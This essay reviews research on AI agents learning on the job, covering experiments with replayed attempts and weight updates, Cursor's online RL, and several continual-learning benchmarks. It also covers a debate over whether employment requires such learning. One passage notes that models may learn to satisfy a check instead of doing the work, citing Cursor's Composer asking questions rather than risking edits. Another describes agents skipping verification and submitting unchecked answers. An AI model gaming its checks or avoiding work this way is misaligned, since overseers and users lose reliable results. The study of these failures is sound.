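Tasks within an environment have a lot in common, so an agent that learns how the database is organised can reuse that knowledge. Each environment's tasks ran in five different orders.

The agent made 16 separate attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them and made at least one more round of 16 attempts to gain more experience. Each score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a new one.

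The researchers tested four rules for choosing which past attempts to put in the context window, two kinds of weight update (GRPO and SDPO, both with LoRA), and every combination of a rule with an update. The table shows average success rates in per cent. All rows with past attempts use the rule that did best without weight updates. That rule kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

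| Method | Bug reports | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

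Replaying past attempts raised the mean from 28.8% to 49.4%, by far the largest gain from any single method. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can improve with experience. The gain was large in three environments but only about four points on the database, where GRPO alone did slightly better.

Adding GRPO raised the mean by a further 2.2 points, to 51.6%, but this gain is much less certain. The standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO slightly lowered the mean in one of the five task orders, and more than half of the total gain came from another. But it raised the mean under all four selection rules, by up to 6.3 points, so it probably helps somewhat.

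The two kinds of learning also depended on each other. In one set of runs, the researchers retested an agent that had learned both ways, using bug reports it had already seen. It solved 43.8% of them with both its stored attempts and its updated weights, 32.1% without the stored attempts, and 23.6% with the stored attempts but the original weights.

Experience from one kind of work can hurt an agent's performance on another. Stored attempts from the other three environments helped with the bug reports but lowered success on the app tasks.

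### Why experienced agents skipped checks

With past attempts in its context window, the agent searched the code less and looked up fewer instructions for the apps. This was mostly sensible, because it had already learned those things.

But it also began to skip steps that depended on the current task. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any query first. In one app task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and ask three of them for their $29.75 shares. In one attempt, it relied on past records, asked each person for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent that had also trained with GRPO divided 119 by 4, sent the requests, and read all three back before submitting.

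Past records have this effect because the agent uses them both as a source of facts and as examples of how to work. An agent that knows the database needs fewer steps, so its later records are shorter, and it then follows those shorter records. The model can't reliably tell which missing steps were unnecessary and which had merely been left out. A human clerk can also start skipping steps after processing hundreds of invoices without a problem.

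GRPO rewards an attempt for succeeding at the current task, regardless of how closely it resembles the old records. With GRPO added, the agent's database queries first became rarer and then recovered, and it still saved time on familiar look-ups. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In one database task, the agent trained with GRPO alone ran a query in all 16 attempts but failed every time, because the grader required the rows in an order that the task had not specified.

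### What one small model cannot show

Qwen3.5-9B is far smaller than the models that companies sell as agents, and the researchers ran it without its step-by-step reasoning mode. A stronger model might check new answers by itself, which would leave less for GRPO to fix. It might also make better use of feedback, which would help SDPO. SDPO's poor results may also be partly due to the set-up, because it had three training steps per task while GRPO had eight.

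The task sequences were also short. The longest in the main experiment had 44 tasks, and an extra run on a toxicology database had 64. An accounts clerk might get through 64 tasks in a day. The main experiment didn't measure whether the agent kept its general abilities, and it included no written notes or summaries.

Finally, few offices could provide the agent's training conditions. GRPO learned from 32 attempts at every task, each made in a fresh copy of the environment and scored by an automatic grader.

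### CLaaS: learning from one attempt

Fallah and colleagues designed CLaaS (continual learning as a service) for agents that get only one attempt at each situation. The agent sends its requests to a model through an ordinary chat connection. CLaaS saves each attempt with its reward, and a separate chip trains a LoRA adapter on random batches of saved attempts. The server loads the updated adapter while the agent keeps working.

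CLaaS can reuse an attempt only a limited number of times, because the model gradually diverges from the version that produced it. With one training method, results improved as attempts were kept in use for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable beyond that. Another method, SDPO, remained stable with attempts kept for 50 updates.

The test, published in June 2026, used Qwen3-8B and 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the agent improved. The agent followed the rules 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with past examples in its context window, and 75.2% after weight updates with SDPO. Scores on earlier scenarios fell by 4.2 points with SDPO and by 8.9 points with past examples.

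Mirtaheri and colleagues found almost the reverse, with past attempts helping most and SDPO hardly at all, perhaps because the two experiments required different kinds of learning. An agent working on a database needs facts, which are as useful in the context window as in the weights. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit, and examples of old tricks may not prepare a model for a new one. This explanation is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their models and training settings. If it is right, an accounts agent would need both notes for the express-delivery rule and perhaps training to recognise a fraudulent change of bank details.

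### Products that retrain on use

Some coding assistants already learn from their users by changing the model's weights. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company turns those choices into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

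0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

In September 2025, when Cursor's Tab model was handling over 400 million requests a day, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss, so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

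Cursor's Composer, the coding agent with the five-hour cycle, handles longer tasks, and its gains were smaller. Jackson and colleagues report that 2.28% more edits stayed in the code and that the agent responded 10.3% faster. All these figures come from Cursor.

Most companies update their models more slowly. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, and aims some changes at specific complaints from developers. It runs automatic tests on each candidate, has its own staff use it, and tries it on customers. People decide what to change based on feedback, whereas Cursor's system converts users' reactions directly into rewards.

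These products still improve one shared model, though Cursor said in March 2026 that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

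## How much agents improve with experience in tests

Cursor's figures describe one model that improves for all its users. An office manager would want to know whether an agent improves with experience in that particular office. Researchers test this by giving an agent a sequence of related tasks and letting it keep stored information from one task to the next. The results are easy to misread because an agent can do well at the end of a sequence without having learned anything from the earlier tasks.

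### Measuring what experience added

Suppose two agents spend a month processing invoices. In the last week, agent A gets 80% of them right and agent B gets 50%. A is better at the job, but it may have been just as good on the first day. Even a rising score would not prove that an agent had improved, because the last week's invoices may have been easier.

The remedy is to run each agent twice on the same invoices. In the stateful run, the agent keeps its history or notes from earlier work. In the stateless run, it starts every invoice with nothing stored. The gain is the difference:

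gain = stateful score − stateless score

An easy invoice is easy in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. So does the agent's prior ability.

| Agent | Stateful score | Stateless score | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 2 ÷ 22 = 9% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20 ÷ 70 = 29% |

B learned far more than A, though a firm would still rather have A. The last column shows the gain as a share of the most the agent could have gained, which is the top score minus its stateless score. This accounts for a strong agent having less room to improve, and puts tests with different scoring systems on one scale.

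### Six kinds of work with something to discover

In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues published *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench), a test built around this measure. It has six sequences of problems, each with a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in training and that stays useful from one problem to the next.

In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers abbreviated the column names and stored electronics prices in cents but all other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero, so an agent that remembers how the database works can score higher by running fewer queries. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer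 true.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window had the largest gain of any system. The table gives its average score per problem. A perfect score is 1 on the first four tasks, 0.162 on the medical studies and 9.49 on poker.

| Task | Problems | What the agent could discover | Stateless | Stateful | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast demand grows for each type of product | 0.43 | 0.83 | 71% |
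| Questions about a database | 40 | What the columns mean | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Listing radio transmitters | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | How two software projects are organised | 0.37 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 | What affects survival across all the studies | 0.03 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | 2.64 | 2.83 | 3% |

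The shares, calculated from Asawa and colleagues' totals, average 25.4%. The improvement on the first four tasks is substantial, which is consistent with Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding that a model with fixed weights can learn from its past attempts.

But nearly half of the average comes from the sales forecasts, and the other five tasks average only 16%. Agents can also do better on the sales task through simple record-keeping. Each year the agent receives the previous year's sales from one of three stores, and the fictional company discards its older files. The agent keeps its own working folder, so an agent that saves each file there soon has far more data to work from.

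Even an experienced person could not get full marks on CL-Bench, because that would require fixing every bug in a single step and answering all 40 database questions without running a query. An average of 25% therefore does not mean that the agent learned a quarter of what a good employee would have. Work is under way to measure human performance on some of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's public leaderboard. Without those figures, CL-Bench can be used to compare agents with each other but not with a new employee.

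### Plain history against memory systems

CL-Bench compared several ways of storing experience. The simplest keeps the whole conversation in the context window for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

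The table gives the average share of the possible gain, in per cent. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Codex has no range because the researchers had limited resources for running it.

| Model | Plain history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | – | – | 23.9 ± 5.7 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 14.6 (Codex) |
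| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms systems designed to manage memory, but their results only partly support this. Plain history did outperform ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run with the same model ($62.80 against $18.40). Mem0's gain equalled that of plain history, although its final scores were somewhat lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain history, but the ranges overlap.

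Some of these figures have since changed. In November 2026 Snorkel AI listed the GPT-5.4 gains as 18.9% for plain history, 22.4% for Mem0 and 15.6% for the notepad, twice the notepad figure in the paper. The leaderboard still covered the same 12 systems, so it did not include models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

CL-Bench also favors plain history because its sequences are short enough for much of that history to fit in the context window. Six months of office work would not fit. The results indicate that today's memory systems lose useful information, but they don't show that a firm could do without them.

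### When experience makes an agent worse

Agents can do worse with experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) over the 120 poker hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. It had the best result of any system on the sales forecasts with the same notepad, so its notes were not always bad. Each poker opponent keeps the same habits, but a new one takes over after 10 to 35 hands, and a rule that worked against one opponent can lose money against the next.

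An agent can also overreact to recent feedback. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of king-size beds for the next five years. Its score barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. Although it had several years of experience to draw on, it then reacted to the latest result by deciding it had underestimated demand for the same beds, and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

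The opposite failure occurred in the medical studies, where one agent had stored useful material from earlier studies but did not recognise that it needed it. Each study recorded only some of the relevant facts about its patients, so the agent had to combine it with earlier ones to estimate survival for 36 groups. At the fifteenth study, the agent dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to a different study and gave the same estimate for all 28.

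*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar problem with two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Its test, Trainee-Bench, places an agent in a simulated company as an intern, with tasks such as checking transactions and attending meetings. To test learning, the researchers created 50 two-day scenarios in which the second day had the same kinds of tasks in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agent found out which checks it had failed and wrote lessons for itself.

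Both models did worse on the second day. GPT-4o's partial score, the average share of checks passed per task, fell from 42% to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 36% to 33%. The two models' scores fell by 11 and 12 points on easy tasks but rose by 4 and 3 points on hard ones. Fu and colleagues explain that the agent often failed a different check on the second day, so the lesson from the first day didn't help. On easy tasks, it had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons it wrote could mislead it.

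The comparison is less strict than CL-Bench's, because the first day served as the control. Rerunning the second day without the lessons would have shown whether its tasks were harder. Newer models may also write better lessons, and most of the systems in CL-Bench improved with experience overall. But the poker result shows that a much newer model can still perform worse with its notes than without them.

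### Learning from a verdict and from the right answer

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) compared how much an agent learned from being told only whether it had succeeded with how much it learned from a full correction. They work for The Memory Company and tested its own product, a memory system called Spark. The results are dated July 2026.

The agent served bank customers, played by another model, in 97 tasks. It could always search about 700 policy documents. The researchers ran all 97 tasks once, then repeated the full set three more times, with a new conversation each time. They compared three conditions:

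- The agent kept nothing between conversations.
- After each conversation, it learned only whether the result was right or wrong, and wrote a note.
- After a failure, it also received the correct sequence of actions before writing its note.

Mistral Large solved 6.4% of its attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based on verdicts and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. The gain from corrections was 10.6 points, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 15.7. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers did not test with verdicts alone, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

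Corrections were especially useful on the 84 tasks that Mistral Large had failed in all four attempts without notes. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only five with verdicts. Fu and colleagues found a larger difference on hard tasks. Hints written by people raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while the model's own repeated reflection added only 0.04. The hints simplified the planning for each task, so they made the tasks easier as well as teaching the model.

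Both experiments suggest that agents are better at using a lesson than at working it out for themselves. A new clerk also needs corrections, but a manager would expect to give fewer over time and would expect each one to last. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral Large failed at the next attempt 35% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 17% of the time.

### Whether lessons carry over to new problems

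The improvement in *Learning on the Job* came almost entirely from meeting the same problem again. The agent collected notes on most of the 97 tasks during the first round, but they hardly helped it with unfamiliar customers. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in that round, compared with 22 without notes. By the fourth round, it solved 48.

Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule, so there is little to transfer. They also argue that the agent was not just storing answers, because each note is a general rule about what to do in a certain situation, the customer says something different each time, and one model can use another's notes. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of its attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, more than with its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.4% with Mistral Large's.

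The exchange of notes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped it too. The varied conversations are better evidence, because the agent had to recognise the situation before it could apply the rule. This is useful in an office where the same problems keep coming back, but a clerk who could handle only disputes they had already seen would still need a lot of supervision.

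CL-Bench offers some evidence on transfer because its conditions change within a sequence. Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only older experience to use, from the gain on later problems. GPT-5.4 with plain history gained almost nothing on those first problems. They make up a small part of each sequence, so any gain from them was bound to be small, but some other systems gained more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most, though it adapted more slowly afterwards. Written notes may therefore have an advantage over plain history that doesn't show in the average gain.

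### Whole assignments in 89 occupations

CL-Bench's problems are small compared with most office work. The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses longer assignments written by more than 50 professionals. It has 120 ladders covering 89 occupational roles. Each ladder has five levels, and the agent has to pass one level before it can attempt the next.

One ladder is about a team whose chips contain an old version of a processor design. At the first level, the agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then uses that list to investigate a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers who already bought the chips. The agent keeps its notes across levels and ladders, while the model's weights stay fixed.

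The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness twice. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed received feedback about the general area of the problem and could revise and resubmit its work.

| System | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and revision | Ladders completed, feedback and revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
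| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| GLM 5.3 in OpenClaw | 6.2% | 11.5% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in both runs. Across all 17 systems, feedback and one revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These figures are useful for judging how well agents complete professional assignments, but they don't measure how much agents improve with experience. To show learning, an agent that corrects a report after feedback would also have to avoid the same mistake in the next one. In the second run, agents could do both, and because passing one level opens the next, a single successful revision could also lead to several more passes.

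Ordinary reliability also matters a great deal. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has about 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. An agent that met each item 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a 19-item checklist 56% of the time and a 37-item checklist only 32% of the time. Its pass rate would therefore fall at later levels even if its memory were perfect. Pass rates fall further because an agent that fails the second level automatically fails the three after it.

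The strict checklist also makes grading errors matter more. An AI agent grades the submissions, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 checklist items. Any one of the roughly 23 disagreements could change whether a submission passed.

In the runs with feedback, the median system passed the second level in 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. Learning could have contributed to this increase, but the pass rate would probably have risen even without it, because the agents reached the fifth level only in ladders that suited them.

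A stateless run, in which the harness returns to its original state before each ladder, would help to separate these explanations. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a run but reports no results from it. Even that run would measure only what agents carry from one ladder to another. To measure learning within a ladder, researchers would have to erase the agent's notes between levels but keep its earlier files. Many later assignments depend on those files, and an agent could find what it needs there without remembering anything, just as the accounts agent could look up last month's invoice.

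The choice of harness made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and with feedback they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better handling of stored experience could explain some of this gap, but so could better tools or instructions. Newer models did not always do better. In Hermes-Agent with feedback, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, while the older Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%.

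### How long the tested experience lasts

An accounts clerk who processes 200 invoices a week handles about 5,200 in six months. The tests are much shorter.

| Test | Length of the related experience |
| --- | --- |
| Asawa and colleagues | 12 to 120 problems per sequence |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Five assignments per ladder |
| Tablan and colleagues | Four conversations about each problem |
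| Fu and colleagues | Two simulated days, with two to six tasks in each scenario |

A complete run of the *Continual Learning Exam* is longer than the table suggests. With feedback, Claude Opus 5 worked for about 59 hours and reached 378 of the 600 assignments, moving between dozens of workplaces, including a chip team, a hospital and a law office. But it rarely stayed at one for more than five assignments, so the run was more like a series of very short temporary jobs than six months in one post.

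Asawa and colleagues say they didn't make their sequences longer because of the cost and the difficulty of validation. A longer test might show more learning, since Claude Sonnet 5 was still improving in the fourth round of bank customers. It might also show less, because after several hundred tasks the plain history would no longer fit in the context window and more of the agent's notes would be out of date.

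## Does holding a job require learning on the job?

In tests, agents can improve with experience, though mostly on problems similar to ones they have already worked on. This limitation matters less to employers in jobs that people do as well in their first week as in their fiftieth, because those jobs require little learning. Patel (2025) argued that office work is rarely like that, and that agents cannot be employees until they learn as employees do.

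### The argument and an unstated assumption

Patel began with his own podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the work after a recording, such as tidying up automatic transcripts, picking out clips to post online and helping him write essays one passage at a time. He rated the results 5 out of 10, even though models should do well at short, self-contained, text-only tasks like these. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite a transcript, but he still hired a person to do it because he had no way to make the model better at the work over time.

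His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Deployed models do not improve in this way.
3. Better prompts, summaries of earlier sessions and custom training cannot make up for it.
4. Agents therefore cannot work as employees, even where they can do many of the subtasks.

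The conclusion also requires that a model doesn't start so far ahead that it has no need to improve. Patel granted that models may start above the average person at many tasks. Suppose a new employee's work scores 40 out of 100 at first, rises steadily to 90 over six months and stays there, while an agent scores 75 throughout. The employee overtakes the agent after about four months. But if the employee stays for T months (six or more), their average score over that time is

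90 − 150/T

which reaches 75 only after ten months. If the agent scores 85, the employee has to stay for 30 months to match its average. Better models can therefore weaken Patel's argument without learning anything on the job.

Patel also estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, though even a loss well below that would be enormous. He gave no calculation, and nobody can check the figure against events because progress did not stop. Employment also depends on much more than whether an agent could fill a given job.

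### What Patel has changed since

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an argument based on what AI companies were buying. They were paying for simulated environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People do not have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel reasoned that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

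Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered this in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said the aim was for models to generalise, not to cover every skill in training. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, and began to generalise only when trained on text from across the internet. He expects practice on a wide range of tasks to have the same effect. That would explain the spending, but an agent with general skill in accounting software would still have to learn where a particular firm books express delivery.

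In June, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once somebody solved continual learning, although he expected a broken early version first. In his December essay, he expected more gradual progress and compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He also expected that even after a lot of progress on continual learning, models would still be unable to do all knowledge work because they would lack something else.

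Patel still considers the gap important. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he said that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack, and he called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. This claim is much easier to defend than the one from June 2025, because it could be true even if agents fill many individual jobs.

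### How much people learn by doing a job

Patel's view of employees comes from a small team doing unusual work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel is an exceptional performer, so his work is probably harder to automate than most. Mowshowitz thinks that most hours of white-collar work go to standard tasks that don't add to a worker's knowledge in subtle ways. Matt Reardon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused Patel of the common mistake of thinking that the work you know best is especially hard to automate.

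Patel's best reply is in his December essay, where he wrote that a worker does a hundred things every day that need judgement and context learned on the job, and that these differ between people and from one day to the next. Outsiders can easily overlook this kind of knowledge. An accounts clerk's job description, for example, would not list knowing which supplier always sends its invoices twice.

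Neither side measured any of this, but some of what Mowshowitz wrote supports Patel. He pointed out that many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and that firms often hire for what they will need in year four or later. He also cited an estimate from Claude Opus, which he found reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. This is only a model's guess, but if it is roughly right, people do slightly more than half of their learning in schools and training courses, which a model's pre-training might replace.

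### A difference of degree

Patel's own experience shows that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, and its next suggestions were good. By the following session, the model had lost what it had learned. His complaint is therefore that the improvement doesn't last, and the test results on stored attempts and notes show that a harness can preserve some of it. In practice, this was still unreliable in 2026. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes agents' difficulty in learning their users' preferences. In one example, Claude's memory led it to mention a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

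In a comment on Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the idea that human learning is different in kind from AI learning. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, learning a lot from each instance. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. Reinforcement learning could use both kinds of feedback. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are worse than people at two parts of this process.

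The first is checking their own work. The check also has to stay accurate when the model trains on it, which is harder. Otherwise the model may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work, as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions rather than risk a bad edit.

The second is sample efficiency. An office produces little feedback, so an agent has to learn a great deal from each piece.

Greenblatt thinks developers are improving both. But a difference of degree can determine whether an agent is useful to an employer. If an agent needs several hundred corrections to learn what a clerk learns from one, the office manager will stop correcting it long before that. Greenblatt largely accepted this. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He and Patel disagree more about the remedy,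 since Greenblatt thinks better versions of existing methods might be enough.

### Notes in place of experience

Patel explained why instructions can't replace practice by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next student, but nobody learns to play, however good the notes become.

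Mowshowitz was not convinced. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes at once and look up far more. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary, and can build tools for the student to use. The analogy works best for physical skills, which are very hard to put into words, while the rule about express delivery fits in one sentence.

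Mowshowitz thought that Patel's essay-writing problem was a "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could save them and load them at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other, though he did not know whether that worked yet.

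These are good answers to the particular complaints but weaker answers to the general one, because somebody has to notice what is worth saving. Patel said that his human editors had noticed many small things themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked. If he has to find each lesson, choose the examples and keep the collection up to date, he is doing part of the job he wanted to hand over.

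*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends notes as a replacement for weight updates, gives that work to the model. After each task, the model writes short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up later. The essay includes a rough budget:

- The context window holds 1 million tokens, and a task needs 500,000 of them. That leaves 500,000 for memories.
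- The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, or 10,000 a day.
- The space lasts for 500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days.

If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, it would take 500 days to fill a 500,000-token space. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories and compresses them. An accounts agent that handled 40 invoices a day and wrote 1,000 tokens about each would fill the space in under 13 days, but it would learn nothing worth recording from most invoices.

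Space may therefore be less of a problem than the quality of the notes. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and how that copy will react to the note. The essay concedes that current models are not very good at this and sketches an untested way to train them, which is to give each model's notes to a new copy and reward the original model according to how well both perform, with a penalty for long notes. Some of the copy's tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that it also learns when to ignore them.

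Even good notes would mainly supply information. The essay relies on the next release to improve the model's general ability, which is reasonable if a job consists of applying known skills to local facts, but less so if the worker has to develop a skill that nobody can describe.

### Training a model for each job

Patel's June essay partly responded to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had appeared on his podcast. Bricken had argued that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on the tasks was valuable and easy enough to collect. If developers could train a model for each task beforehand, the models would not have to learn on the job.

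Patel replied that more data would automate more subtasks without producing an employee. In December he gave an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem that AI developers could easily train for. Patel disagreed with this reasoning because a laboratory will not build a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, and another for its next small task, when it can explain each task to a person.

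Some invented figures illustrate when each of them would be right. Suppose custom training costs £50,000 and saves one laboratory five hours of a technician's time a week, at £30 an hour. That saves £7,800 a year, so the training would take more than six years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may change its methods before then. If 100 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, the same training would save them £780,000 a year in total. Collecting data job by job therefore makes much more sense for tasks that many employers share than for tasks specific to one employer.

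Mowshowitz argued that few companies invest heavily in training AI "employees" now because a better general model will soon arrive. If progress stalled, the investment would become more worthwhile. A specialised model would not have to handle every case if it could recognise unfamiliar ones and pass them to a supervisor, as an employee does. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) claim in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the cost of continual learning "scales with generality", so narrower models should be cheaper to keep up to date. Both work for Baseten, which sells services for running AI models.

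A developer could also specialise a general model in stages, training it first for accounting, then for the tax rules of one country, then for one large firm. A podcast with a handful of staff could not afford its own training stage today, but Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's transcript problem, and that companies simply had not turned this into an easy-to-use product.

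A specialised model is still only as current as its training data. In the earlier example, specialisation might raise the agent's score from 75 to 85, so an employee would need 30 months instead of ten to match its average. But if the work changes, the agent's score will fall until somebody trains it again.

### What stops agents first

Greenblatt also questioned whether learning was the main obstacle. In June 2025, agents working alone on software could not match people who had three hours for the same task, which is too little time to learn much about an employer. He thought these agents usually failed because they were bad at acting over many steps or were confused.

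Coding agents have since improved a great deal without any breakthrough in continual learning. Karpathy revised his opinion of them in February 2026 and attributed their improvement since December to higher quality, better coherence over long tasks and more tenacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). This supports Greenblatt's view, as do agents' failures on projects whose instructions contain everything they need.

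It does not refute Patel, because fixing one weakness can expose another. An agent that cannot finish a three-hour task fails before its lack of experience matters. In their February conversation, Amodei told Patel that unreliable computer use was one obstacle to deployment. Patel answered that even perfect computer use would not let him hand over a job. By then he rated models at about 7 out of 10 for choosing clips, up from 5, but he still couldn't help them improve as he could an employee.

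### Whether AI companies think they need it

Amodei thinks AI agents may not need continual learning to hold a job. He said that training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning resembles learning on the job, though it is a little weaker and more short-term. He said the two together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and were certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and he gave it a good chance of success.

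Amodei's main evidence was coding. He said that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that programming is a special case, because a codebase is an external memory. Amodei replied that this proved his point, because people take perhaps six months to learn a codebase and the model learns it by reading.

Both points seem right. Reading can replace months of experience when that experience has been written down, and programmers write down an unusual amount of what they do. How well this works in other jobs depends on how much of the work is recorded. Amodei also estimated that a million tokens might represent days or weeks of human learning, well short of the six months that Patel's editors needed.

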